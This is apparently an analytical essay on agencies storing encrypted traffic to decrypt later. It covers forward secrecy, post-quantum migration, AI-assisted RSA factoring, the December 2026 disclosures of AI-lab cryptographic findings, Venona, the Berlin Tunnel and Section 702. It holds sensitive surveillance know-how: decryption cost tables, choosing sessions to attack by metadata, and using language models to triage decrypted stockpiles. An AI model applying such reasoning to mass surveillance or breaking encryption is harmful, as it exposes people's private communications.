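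If a ministry's mail server handled 200,000 sessions in 2010 under one RSA key, an agency that obtains the key can read all of them. If the server used forward secrecy for the same number of sessions in 2021, the agency must attack each session it wants to read. Messaging apps such as Signal also replace their keys repeatedly during a conversation, so obtaining one key may expose only a few messages.

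These separate attacks may still share some of their work, because every session on a given elliptic curve uses the same public constants. With the best published general method, attacking 10,000 sessions together takes about 100 times the work of attacking one (100 is the square root of 10,000). This has made no practical difference so far, because attacking even one session is far beyond any computer. A new method might let the attacks share more of the work, or none of it.

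### Why new encryption does not protect old recordings

Post-quantum cryptography means encryption and signature methods designed to resist quantum computers. The US standards agency, NIST, has approved ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both rely on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions) instead of on factoring or elliptic curves. A mail server that switches to ML-KEM today will use it in every later handshake, but its owner cannot replace the old handshakes that a rival has already recorded.

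The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the danger as an inequality. An organisation has a problem if

*x* + *y* > *z*

where *x* is how long its secrets must stay secret, *y* is how long it will take to switch, and *z* is how long it will be before somebody can break the old encryption. Take a foreign ministry whose secrets stay sensitive for 15 years, which needs four years to switch, and whose present encryption will last another ten. When the break comes, a rival will be able to read nine years of traffic that is still sensitive, from five years ago to four years from now. If the ministry switched overnight, it would reduce the nine years to five, but no further.

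In the NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023), three US agencies warned that attackers could target sensitive information now and decrypt it later with quantum computers. President Trump repeated the warning in a June 2026 executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House). By December the NSA (2026) was stating as fact that adversaries "are already collecting encrypted information". No government has published a case in which a rival opened modern encrypted traffic this way. The United States has presumably also collected encrypted messages to decrypt later, since its rules let the NSA keep them longer than most other messages.

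Intelligence agencies will be able to record vulnerable traffic for years to come. The order requires federal agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum cryptography by 2030 or 2031, depending on the use, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). Some popular services switched much earlier. Signal added a post-quantum method to its handshakes in 2023, and Google's Chrome browser did so by default in 2024. Each uses the new method alongside an elliptic curve, so an attacker has to break both.

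### AI and the factoring of RSA keys

The clearest public results concern short RSA keys. Researchers measure progress by factoring challenge numbers that the company RSA published for anyone to try. The record had been 829 bits since 2020. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with its Devin coding agent, and 16 days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). The agents used known factoring methods, adapting existing open-source software to graphics processors (GPUs) and running it on idle machines.

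Factoring a 1,024-bit key takes roughly 30 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one, by the usual formula for the fastest published method. Weis said that 1,024-bit keys were now vulnerable to many organisations with GPUs in data centres. A large intelligence agency could probably have factored some of these keys years ago. The change is that more states can afford to do so, and that AI did much of the specialised programming.

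Google DeepMind's agents, working with human experts, found two further weaknesses in older 1,024-bit RSA systems, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026). One defeats older protections on digital signatures, which could help someone forge a signature today but doesn't help an agency read a recording. The other concerns factoring 1,024-bit keys in bulk. This is more useful against stored recordings, because an agency may hold them from thousands of servers, each with its own key.

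Most of this traffic is old because certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for websites' keys, stopped issuing 1,024-bit certificates around the end of 2013. Web sessions that depend on those certificates are mostly at least 13 years old, though neglected equipment used short keys for longer. By the same formula, breaking the 2,048-bit keys that replaced them takes about a billion times as much work, and neither the records nor DeepMind's findings make that feasible.

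### The December 2026 disclosures

Two sets of findings became public within a few days, and many people confused them. On 30 November, Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography, including a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, reported that outside cryptographers publicly said the attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks that are already impractical. The attack also requires a quantum computer. These papers therefore give an agency no way to open anything it holds today.

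On 2 December the NSA urged the owners of US national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography at once, citing AI companies' disclosure of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The same day the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office said jointly that these advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the warning to Anthropic's lattice papers, which was a natural assumption at the time.

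Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a correction in a joint statement on 5 December. They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies had reported them to the US government but withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also brought forward the switch of their own systems to the first half of 2027.

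The next day VandeHei (2026) gave a fuller account in the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, without naming his sources. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, but VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. Part of this fits an earlier report in The Information, quoted in int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), that OpenAI's chief research officer had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography.

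Neither the government nor the companies have identified the affected systems or explained whether the discoveries weaken them or break them completely (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). Experts who spoke to Geller saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

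#### What outsiders infer

Many specialists doubt the security of elliptic curves with 256-bit keys, the kind used in most forward-secret connections of the past decade. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026), who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, concluded from the NSA's recommendations that these curves were probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that a source the security writer Bruce Schneier considered reliable told him P-256, one of these curves, was broken. Schneier cautioned that cryptographers may call a method "broken" if an attacker can defeat it with less work than its designers promised, even if the attack is still too expensive to carry out.

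The NSA's guidance is weaker evidence than it looks. It tells organisations to look for several kinds of algorithm, including elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521. But those algorithms were already missing from the agency's approved lists, and the agency did not describe any of them as broken or weakened. Garrett (2026) explained in *What do we do with keys?* that the NSA usually approves only one algorithm in each family, so leaving one out does not mean that it is insecure.

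Opinions differ on whether RSA is at risk. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing and that organisations should assume both RSA and elliptic curves could be at risk. Yet *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a possible stopgap. The agency probably would not have done so if it thought long RSA keys were about to fail, and Prince may have been giving cautious advice. On the public evidence, 256-bit elliptic curves are the more likely weak point, but this could easily be wrong.

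### How a real weakness can still open nothing

Cryptographers measure strength in bits. If a method has *n* bits of strength, the best attack takes about 2^*n* steps, so each lost bit halves the work. A 256-bit elliptic curve was supposed to have about 128 bits of strength.

The next table assumes an agency has 100,000 AI chips that together perform a million billion steps a second and cost $1 billion a year to run. These are invented round numbers, and the steps in a new kind of attack might be slower or faster.

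| Strength left | Time to open one session | Sessions opened in a year | Cost per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | 11 million billion years | None | Beyond any budget |
| 80 bits | 38 years | None | $38 billion |
| 70 bits | 2 weeks | 27 | $37 million |
| 60 bits | 19 minutes | 27,000 | $37,000 |
| 50 bits | 1 second | 28 million | $36 |

A discovery that removed 50 bits of strength would be one of the greatest in the history of cryptography, but it would still leave 78 bits, and the agency's chips would need almost ten years to break one session. The companies could therefore have found serious weaknesses, seen no immediate threat to the public, and still believed that a large enough computer might succeed. Attacks usually improve after they are discovered, and removing another 10 or 20 bits would make decryption far faster.

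The table also shows why decryption could threaten a few foreign officials without threatening the public. At $37 million a session, no criminal would decrypt somebody's online banking, and an agency might buy only a handful of sessions a year. At $37,000, an agency could read selected traffic from every important foreign ministry but still could not search everybody's messages. The price would have to fall to the lowest levels in the table before an agency could decrypt a large part of the stockpile and have models read it like any other backlog.

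### Which stored sessions would open first

The order depends on the strength of each handshake and on how many sessions one success opens.

| Stored traffic | What one success opens | Prospect at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions set up with 1,024-bit RSA, mostly before 2014 | Every recorded session under that key | Within reach of organisations with many GPUs |
| Sessions set up with 2,048-bit RSA and no forward secrecy, mostly before 2018 | Every recorded session under that key | Out of reach with published methods |
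| Forward-secret sessions on 256-bit elliptic curves, common since the early 2010s | One session, or part of a conversation | Depends on the undisclosed findings |
| Sessions with a post-quantum handshake, mostly since 2024 | One session, or part of a conversation | No practical attack known |
| Traffic whose keys couriers delivered by hand | Varies | Unaffected by flaws in public-key cryptography |

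The last row includes some of the traffic that agencies want most. Armed forces and foreign ministries have long sent secret keys by courier, so messages encrypted with those keys contain no public-key handshake to attack. To read them, an agency needs a stolen key, a flaw in the cipher or a mistake by the people who used it, such as the duplicated key pages that let American codebreakers read some Soviet cables in the Venona project. Breaking elliptic-curve cryptography would reveal more about what officials wrote in private apps and ordinary webmail than about what they sent through their most secure systems.

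Some encrypted connections reveal much more than others for the same effort. Two offices may send all their traffic through a single encrypted tunnel and change its key only every hour or so. Breaking one of those keys exposes about an hour of everyone's email and calls, while breaking the key to a single web visit may expose only a weather forecast.

#### Choosing sessions by their metadata

If an agency holds ten billion forward-secret sessions and can open 27,000 a year, it can read about one in 370,000 each year. It cannot use triage methods that work on transcripts, because it has no words to search until it decrypts a session. It has to choose sessions by metadata, such as the two addresses, the time, the length of the connection and the amount of data. In older versions of TLS, the handshake also reveals the name of the website.

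If one session in 10,000 contains something important, an agency that opened 27,000 at random would find about three. If it used metadata to select sessions of which one in 50 was important, it would find about 540. That is the same improvement as cutting the work needed to break each session by a factor of 200, or removing nearly eight more bits of strength. For example, the agency could look for an adviser's phone that connected to a ministry's mail server the night before a summit, or for a large upload shortly before a missile test.

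Hindsight helps here too, but only if the agency kept the metadata and can still link it to the right person. A wrong link wastes a decryption as well as an analyst's time. A state with well-organised records could therefore learn more than one with a slightly better attack but poor records, which supports the diffusion view's emphasis on data and organisation.

Language models are useful after decryption. They can read a session for a few cents, whether it cost as little as $36 or as much as $37 million to decrypt, so an agency would have good reason to read all of it. They could also help choose which sessions to decrypt next, because a decrypted email may mention another account or the date of a meeting.

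### Why a secret method is worth more than a published one

If somebody publishes a method for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography, an agency that already had the method can still use it on stored recordings, but it loses much of its advantage. Its targets switch to new encryption, which gradually ends the supply of readable traffic. They also assume that rivals have read their old messages, so they can withdraw an exposed informant or abandon a plan. Every other agency can start decrypting its own stockpile, including messages from the state that had the method first.

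An agency that keeps its method secret, by contrast, can go on collecting from people who trust their encryption. But it must use what it learns sparingly, because if it acts on too many decrypted messages, its targets may guess that it can read them.

Since the December disclosures, foreign governments have known that they should switch, and foreign mathematicians have known that there is something to find, although the NSA and the companies have kept the methods secret. Officials fear that China could steal the work. Even without theft, the methods may not stay secret. Researchers at two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months, and both companies acknowledged that "American labs are not the only research labs".

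Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, speculates that the NSA has long had an expensive attack on 256-bit elliptic curves and revealed the danger only because AI had made the secret impossible to keep. In 2015 the NSA dropped P-256 from its approved algorithms and advised suppliers who had not yet adopted elliptic curves to wait for post-quantum methods, citing progress in quantum computing. Wang finds this reason unconvincing because the NSA also put RSA back on its approved list that year, although quantum computers threaten RSA too. But the agency may have wanted to avoid the expense of switching algorithms twice in quick succession, and there is no public evidence that it ever had such an attack. Soghoian also asks whether the NSA knew, and accepts that only people with access to classified information can answer.

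If Wang is right, the NSA has been able to open selected sessions from its stockpile for a decade, and AI will reduce its lead by giving others the same ability. If the discovery was new to the NSA, the United States may have gained a lead in 2026, provided the method becomes affordable before rivals find it.

The NSA also protects American government systems, many of which use the same kinds of encryption as foreign systems. By calling for a rapid switch, it gave up some foreign traffic that it might have been able to read in future. That suggests it either expected others to find the weaknesses soon or cared more about protecting American secrets than reading foreign ones. The warning did not protect the foreign traffic that the NSA had already stored.

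## How much are old intercepts still worth?

The facts in a stored message may no longer be true by the time an agency decrypts it or an AI model first reads it. A tank battalion's position is usually out of date by evening, but the name of a spy in a foreign ministry stays valuable for as long as the spy works there, and often longer. The best public evidence on the value of old intercepts comes from the Cold War, when American and British staff spent years reading Soviet messages long after they were sent.

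### How quickly information loses value

The half-life formula from the comparison of early and late readers also shows how different kinds of information age. If a fact is worth V₀ when somebody intercepts it, its value after time *t* is

V(*t*) = V₀ × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *h* is the half-life, the time in which the fact loses half its value. No agency has published half-lives for its intelligence, so the two here are invented. A mobile unit's position has a half-life of six hours, and the membership of a spy network has one of ten years. Two days is eight half-lives for the position, which leaves 1/256 of its value, or 0.4 per cent. For the network, two days is about 1/1,826 of a half-life, which leaves 99.96 per cent.

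| Age of the message | Unit's position (half-life 6 hours) | Spy network (half-life 10 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 50% | Almost 100% |
| 1 day | 6% | Almost 100% |
| 2 days | 0.4% | Almost 100% |
| 1 year | Nothing | 93% |
| 5 years | Nothing | 71% |
| 10 years | Nothing | 50% |
| 36 years | Nothing | 8% |

One call can contain both information that quickly loses its value and information that keeps it. Suppose a colonel phones a depot, says where his regiment is, and calls the supply officer by name. If the position makes up 90 per cent of the call's value that day and the name 10 per cent, a week later practically all the remaining value is in the name. An analyst searching a ten-year-old stockpile should therefore look for information about people, organisations and equipment rather than past locations.

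The formula also gives a value for a whole stockpile. If an agency collects equally valuable material every day for *T* years, what is left at the end equals

(*h* / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−*T*/*h*))

years of fresh collection, where ln 2 is about 0.69. After 20 years, the stored information on spy networks is worth nearly 11 years of new collection. The stored positions are worth less than nine hours of it.

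Some facts lose their value all at once. A password keeps its full value until its owner changes it. A warning of an attack on Tuesday is useless as a warning on Wednesday, though investigators may still want it. A radar's design matters until the last unit leaves service, which can take decades. The lowest offer a government will accept in a negotiation is of no use to the other side once both have signed. But messages from ten negotiations may show that the government's diplomats always give way in the last two days.

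### Venona

Venona, an American project to read old Soviet telegrams, ran from 1943 to 1980. According to the NSA's own history, the US Army had been collecting encrypted telegrams between Moscow and its missions abroad since 1939, but nobody had studied them. On 1 February 1943 Gene Grabeel, a schoolteacher until weeks earlier, began work on an unsorted pile of several thousand. She and her colleagues spent the first months sorting them by embassy and type of encryption. They found five encryption systems, which turned out to belong to Soviet trade officials, diplomats, the KGB, army intelligence (the GRU) and naval intelligence. "KGB" is the history's term for the state security service, which had other names at the time.

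#### How reused pages exposed the messages

A KGB clerk encrypted each telegram twice. First he replaced each word or phrase with a number from a codebook. Then he added random numbers from a one-time pad, a set of printed pages that only the sender and the receiver had copies of. If nobody reuses a page, the result is unbreakable, because for any message of the right length, some page of random numbers would produce the same encrypted text. An eavesdropper therefore can't tell which message is the real one.

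The Soviet factory that printed the pads duplicated some of the pages. In this invented example, two clerks use the same pad number, 7635, and add each digit separately without carrying:

| | First telegram | Second telegram |
|---|---|---|
| Number from the codebook | 2841 | 5190 |
| Number from the pad | 7635 | 7635 |
| Number sent | 9476 | 2725 |

If an analyst subtracts the second transmitted number from the first, again digit by digit without borrowing, the pad number cancels out. The result, 7751, is the difference between the two codebook numbers, though the analyst still doesn't know either one. With enough such pairs, and good guesses about common words, a team can remove the pad numbers and begin to reconstruct the codebook.

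In the autumn of 1943, Lieutenant Richard Hallock found a weakness in the encryption of Soviet trade messages. These were the largest group of intercepts, and most concerned Lend-Lease, the American programme that sent wartime supplies to allies. They had no intelligence value by the time analysts could read them, but the NSA calls them "absolutely critical" to breaking the KGB's messages. If the army had thrown the trade messages away, it probably could not have read the KGB's either.

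The translators marked passages "unrecoverable" where the Soviets had used a pad page only once. No later computer or AI model can decrypt these passages from the intercepts alone. The web traffic that agencies store today is different, because a better method might one day decrypt it.

#### How much the analysts read, and when

| KGB messages | Share that analysts could read | When they first read most of these |
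|---|---|---|
| New York to Moscow, 1942 | 1.8% | 1953 or later |
| New York to Moscow, 1943 | 15% | 1953 or later |
| New York to Moscow, 1944 | 49% | 1947 to 1952 |
| Washington to Moscow, 1945 | 1.5% | 1947 to 1952 |

The NSA gives no percentage for New York in 1945. Its figure of 1.5 per cent for that year covers the Washington office, which by then was sending twice as many messages as New York. The share of New York messages that analysts read rose from 1942 to 1944, mainly because the factory had duplicated more of the pages the clerks were using. In 1942, so few of those pages were duplicates that analysts read only 23 of nearly 1,300 messages.

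The army's codebreakers first broke into the KGB's encryption in November 1944 but needed almost two more years to read any of the text. On 31 July 1946 Meredith Gardner, the project's main translator, extracted a phrase from a telegram of August 1944. That December he read a two-year-old message that listed the leading scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb.

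The telegrams of 1942 and 1943 used an older and harder codebook, and stayed unread for about ten years. American soldiers had photocopied a partly burned copy of that codebook in a German castle in 1945, but the analysts realised what it was only eight years later, after they had broken into the system without it. Some Soviet naval intelligence messages from 1943 took even longer, because British codebreakers didn't detect their reused pages until 1957. The link between Moscow and Canberra was the only one on which the analysts read some messages soon after the Soviets sent them.

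#### What the messages revealed

The telegrams showed that Soviet intelligence had sources in the US Treasury, the State, War and Justice Departments, and the Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's wartime predecessor. They helped to identify the British diplomat Donald Maclean, as well as Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and Julius Rosenberg, who had spied on the atomic bomb project or helped others to do so. In the KGB messages of 1944 and 1945 alone, the translators found more than a hundred Americans involved with Soviet espionage. William Crowell, who supervised the last stages of Venona, wrote in his foreword to Benson and Warner's *Venona* (1996), a collection of the documents, that there could "no longer be any doubt" that Soviet espionage was widespread and successful in the 1940s.

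Reading a telegram was seldom enough to expose anyone, because the KGB called its agents by cover names. Gardner found Rosenberg's cover names in 1947 and learned that his wife was called Ethel, but the FBI didn't make the final identification until 1950. Gaps in the text could also mislead analysts. In 1948 Gardner thought one telegram described Rosenberg, but two years later the analysts decrypted the missing opening and found that Rosenberg was describing a friend he wanted to recruit.

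A small part of the traffic could still be very valuable. Analysts read only 36 of Washington's telegrams from 1945, and six of those contained material from Maclean.

The delay still did serious damage. The FBI identified Fuchs in the summer of 1949, four years after he had given the Soviet Union details of the bomb, and the Soviets tested their own that August. It was too late to protect the secret, but the old telegrams stopped two spies who could still do harm, because Fuchs was by then working in Britain's atomic programme and Maclean was still in the Foreign Office. It is harder to say how much Venona added to what the FBI already knew. Elizabeth Bentley, a former KGB courier, had named dozens of agents in 1945 but had no documents to prove it. The telegrams later confirmed most of her account.

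#### Why the Soviet Union could not undo the damage

The KGB had learned something of the American project by 1944. From 1945 one of its agents, Bill Weisband, worked in the Russian section of the codebreaking centre. Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer and Soviet spy, received summaries of the translations as part of his job in Washington between 1949 and 1951. But the telegrams were already in American files, and the Soviets "could not, at any rate, get the messages back", according to the NSA's history.

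The KGB could still use the warning in other ways. The NSA says Weisband did very grave damage to American signals intelligence against the Soviet Union, and Maclean fled to Moscow in 1951 before British officers could question him. In the formula, a target that learns of a breach can shorten the half-life of stored intercepts about anything it can still change.

#### Why the work lasted until 1980

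Analysts worked for 37 years on a fixed set of telegrams, mostly from the early 1940s. The FBI, the CIA and British services asked the NSA to keep going because they were still following up leads and hoped to identify more cover names. In 1978 the NSA decided to finish by 1 October 1980. In the project's last two years, according to Benson's history, analysts translated 39 telegrams for the first time. Some were quite significant, though mainly for research into past espionage.

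A final evaluation in January 1980 gave three reasons for stopping: the material was old, investigators had trouble checking leads and finding related records, and analysts had already worked through the most important messages. The work had produced about 3,000 translations. Many cover names remain unidentified, including one for an important source on the atomic bomb. Most of the unidentified names in the New York traffic appear three times or fewer, so a modern model would have little to work with. The models that matched anonymous accounts similarly did badly with people who had written very little.

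### The Berlin Tunnel

In 1955 the CIA and MI6 tapped three cables in East Berlin that carried Soviet military and official traffic. They reached the cables through a 1,476-foot tunnel that started under a warehouse in the American sector. They listened for 11 months and 11 days, until Soviet and East German workers dug up the tap in April 1956.

The CIA's *Berlin Tunnel* (2024) gives the best-known figures: 50,000 reels of tape, 40,000 hours of phone conversations, 443,000 fully transcribed conversations and 1,750 intelligence reports. The agency's secret history of the operation, the CIA's *The Berlin Tunnel Operation* (1968), shows that "fully transcribed" is an overstatement:

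| Phone calls | Two-hour reels | Conversations processed | Fully transcribed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 20,000 | 368,000 | 368,000 |
| German | 13,500 received, 5,500 processed | 75,000 | 17,000 |
| Total | 33,500 received, 25,500 processed | 443,000 | 385,000 |

The 40,000 hours match the Soviet reels alone. Another 8,000 German reels, or 16,000 hours, went unprocessed. The CIA also counts 6 million hours of teletype (typed messages sent by wire), but this figure seems to measure capacity. A six-hour reel could hold up to 216 hours of messages because it recorded many circuits at once, so 29,000 such reels could hold about 6.3 million hours.

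The planners at first arranged staff and equipment for only about a tenth of the material they expected, partly because some officials doubted the tunnel would work. Work on the calls required linguists with near-native Russian, but native speakers could not get security clearance. The CIA searched its personnel files for anyone who claimed to know Russian or German, trained some of them intensively, and never found as many as it wanted. At the peak, 317 people worked on the calls in London and 350 on the teletype in Washington. They finished the backlog on 30 September 1958, more than two years after the tap stopped working.

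Because the delay was so long, the agencies separated urgent material from the rest. Two to four people at the tunnel listened to the most productive lines and sent urgent news to Washington and London every day. In October 1955 the operation revealed a Soviet decision to set up an East German army, in time for Western diplomats to learn of it during a conference in Geneva. The US Army's intelligence staff wrote in March 1956 that the tunnel was their best source of early warning of a Soviet attack.

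In comments from February 1958, when the recordings were at least 21 months old, the CIA's scientific office was impressed by the number of previously unknown people and places in the Soviet atomic programme. Its economists were using the financial material "with great success". Over the whole operation, analysts identified several thousand Soviet officers, several hundred intelligence personnel and about 100 air force installations. The formula predicts this pattern, in which warnings are useful at once and names and places are useful for years. But the CIA chose these comments for a history of its own operation, which quotes no disappointed users.

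Today, transcribing the 40,000 hours of Soviet calls at 20 cents an hour would cost $8,000, and the unprocessed German reels would cost another $3,200. The transcripts would contain more errors than a careful linguist's, but if this had been possible at the time, the agencies would have had them while the colonels on the calls were still in the same jobs.

#### The mole and the question of deception

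George Blake, an MI6 officer who had been working for the KGB since his captivity in Korea, told the Soviets about the tunnel while it was still a plan. They let the work go ahead. According to the CIA, they did so to protect Blake, and later made it look as if they had found the tunnel while repairing faulty cables.

The CIA says that, as far as it can tell, the material was genuine. Many historians had assumed that the Soviets used the lines to feed the West false information, but the CIA says later studies found no such attempt, and its 1968 history had already reported no evidence of deception. The agency was judging its own operation, but the finding is plausible because thousands of people would have had to fake hundreds of thousands of routine calls, and any of them might have given Blake away. The material may still have been incomplete, since the KGB could have kept its own most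 sensitive conversations off those lines.

Blake's exposure also forced the CIA to reconsider whether it could trust material it had finished processing years earlier. It still had the records, so it could compare them with what it had since learned from other sources. An agency that discovers a mole today could use models to make that comparison across a much larger collection.

### The messages of 10 September 2001

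The day before the 11 September 2001 attacks, the NSA intercepted two conversations in Arabic that it did not translate until 12 September. In one, a person presumed to belong to al-Qaeda said that "the match begins tomorrow", according to CNN (2002). In the other, a different person said, "Tomorrow is zero hour." Pincus and Priest, in *NSA Sent a Warning on Eve of 9/11*, give a vaguer version of the first, "The match is about to begin". They also reported that the calls came from sources important enough for translation within two days, though not in the top category, so the NSA apparently met its own deadline.

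A warning like this loses its preventive value suddenly, rather than along a smooth curve. The calls could have helped to prevent an attack only until the first plane hit the World Trade Center at 8:46 the next morning. A current AI model could transcribe and translate two short calls within minutes, so this delay would probably not occur today.

Officials doubted that an earlier translation would have helped. In his *Statement for the Record* to Congress as the NSA's director, Hayden (2002) said that the calls gave no time, place or method and did not mention aircraft. The agency had already reported more than 30 warnings that summer that something was imminent, and none had matched an actual attack. Ahmad Shah Massoud, the leader of the Afghan forces fighting the Taliban, had just been assassinated, and Hayden asked whether the phrases might have referred to that. Other officials said the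 messages would have been too vague to act on even if the NSA had translated them the same day, according to Dawn's *US heard tomorrow is zero hour on Sept 10*.

Hayden was defending his agency, but Congress's Joint Inquiry reached a similar view. Its *Findings and Conclusions* says that it "remains uncertain" whether any of the calls intercepted that month referred to the attacks. CBS News had earlier quoted an intelligence source who said the agencies were not sure.

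#### Older intercepts about the hijackers

Some less famous intercepts are better evidence that stored material is worth searching. In early 1999 the NSA obtained information that connected the name Nawaf al-Hazmi with al-Qaeda. The information was otherwise unremarkable, and the agency kept it in a database without passing it on. Al-Hazmi entered the United States in January 2000 with Khalid al-Mihdhar, and both became hijackers in the September 11 attacks. In spring 2000, American intelligence learned that somebody called "Khaled" had contacted a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East from an unknown location. According to the Joint Inquiry's *Final Report* (2002), the agencies worked out only after the attacks that "Khaled" was al-Mihdhar, calling from inside the United States.

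Unlike the words "zero hour", these facts stayed useful for more than a year. The FBI could have learned whom to look for from a search in August 2001 that linked the name, the contacts and the two men's travel. Hayden played down the 1999 item, saying perfect handling would have added only a surname or two to what the NSA was already reporting in early 2000. The Joint Inquiry found that the CIA, which knew the two men were travelling to the United States, repeatedly missed chances to put them on a watchlist. Better searching would have given the agencies another chance, but they might have missed that too.

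Hayden complained to Congress that it was unfair to his staff for people to second-guess an obscure intercept that "may make more sense today than it did two years ago". Because an intercept can make more sense later, an agency might have a model reread its old files whenever the agency learns a new name.

### From famous cases to modern stockpiles

Historians write about Venona and the Berlin Tunnel because both produced something important and the governments eventually released the documents. If an agency searched 50 old collections, found something valuable in two, and published only those, outsiders would conclude that old collections are usually valuable. Nobody knows how many such searches have failed. Even within Venona, the largest group of messages was about wartime supplies, and analysts learned nothing useful about Soviet policy from it.

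Both collections also came from very good sources. Venona's most valuable telegrams were spies' reports to their headquarters, and the tunnel tapped the calls of Soviet commanders. Bulk collection is not concentrated on such sources. Unit 8200's archive holds roughly 200 million hours, 5,000 times the tunnel's 40,000 hours of Soviet calls. If the archive yielded intelligence reports at the tunnel's rate, it would produce almost nine million, which is implausible because it is made up largely of private conversations.

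Other differences favour modern stockpiles. The final evaluation of Venona reported difficulty finding related records, which were then on paper in scattered offices. An analyst today can check an old name against decades of searchable data within seconds. But people now change phones and accounts far more often than Soviet officers changed posts, so a stored number may no longer lead to its user after two or three years, although family ties, careers and fingerprints last as long as they did then.

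Lower costs change how far back it makes sense to read. If reading a message costs *c*, an agency should stop once the message's remaining value falls below *c*, which happens at the age

*t* = *h* × log₂(V₀ / *c*)

If AI cuts the cost of reading to a hundredth, the cut-off moves back by *h* × log₂(100), or about 6.6 half-lives. That is another 66 years for information on spy networks, which has a half-life of ten years, and another 40 hours for a unit's position. These figures count only the cost of reading, but much of Venona's expense was the investigation needed to identify the person behind a cover name. If AI reduced the total cost of each lead to a quarter, the cut-off would move back by two half-lives, which is 20 years for the networks and 12 hours for the positions.

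## What law, secrecy and suppliers allow agencies to do

A model can search an old message only if the agency still holds it, and an analyst can use the result only if the rules allow the search. American law requires agencies to delete much of the unread material after five or six years and sets conditions on searches for Americans, but it does little to stop the NSA from running models on the foreigners' messages it still holds. Secrecy and dependence on AI companies mostly slow the work.

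### Two kinds of authority

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies require American phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit a certification that sets out what kinds of intelligence the agencies want and how they will handle it. The secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the certification or sends it back, but doesn't choose or review individual targets. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, shows that the number of targets rose by a fifth in 2025, to nearly 350,000.

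If a target writes to somebody in Ohio, the NSA gets that message too. Agencies call this incidental collection. The NSA has always refused to estimate how many Americans' messages it holds as a result, according to Just Security.

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, covers most collection outside the United States, including bulk programmes such as the one in the Bahamas. Each agency writes its own rules under the order, and the Attorney General approves them. No court supervises this collection, and Congress rarely debates it.

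### The lapse of Section 702

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. Members of Congress had long disagreed about reforming it, and Democratic support collapsed when President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, to lead the intelligence office temporarily, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*.

Collection continued anyway, because any order the court has already issued stays in force until it expires, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). The court had approved a one-year certification in March, so the agencies can keep collecting until 17 March 2027. Companies must still comply, and the law still protects them from being sued for doing so.

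After that date, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. If it had as many targets as in 2025, it would have to file about 1,400 applications every working day. In June, two Republican senators asked the administration to look for other ways to get the same intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order.

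The NSA could keep unreviewed messages from the certification's final year until March 2032, because its rules count the five-year limit from the date the certification expires.

In November the heads of the intelligence community, the Justice Department and the CIA asked Congress to restore Section 702. The government says more than 60 per cent of the President's Daily Brief relies on it, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Senior Democrats on both intelligence committees wanted to renew it before the new Congress meets in January. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) announced a letter from 27 groups opposing attaching renewal to the annual defence bill, and Senator Ron Wyden opposed any renewal without major reforms. Negotiators had not settled the question by 18 November, and Section 702 had still not been restored at the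 start of December.

### What stays in the stockpile

The NSA's *Minimization Procedures Used by the National Security Agency* (2024) gives the details of the five-year limit. "Minimisation" means limiting what an agency keeps and shares about Americans. The government resubmits these procedures with each certification, as it did for the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025), so some details may have changed since 2024.

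| Material collected under Section 702 | How long the NSA may keep it |
|---|---|
| Messages that nobody has reviewed | Five years after the certification expires |
| A category of messages that the head of operations decides in writing to keep | A longer period, which the decision must specify |
| Messages that appear to be encrypted or to have a secret meaning | As long as they are useful for codebreaking, then five years from decryption |
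| Keys, passwords and similar technical information | As long as codebreakers use it |
| Foreigners' messages that do not concern Americans, once reviewed | As long as other laws and policies allow |
| Messages between people inside the United States | Until somebody recognises them, with exceptions |

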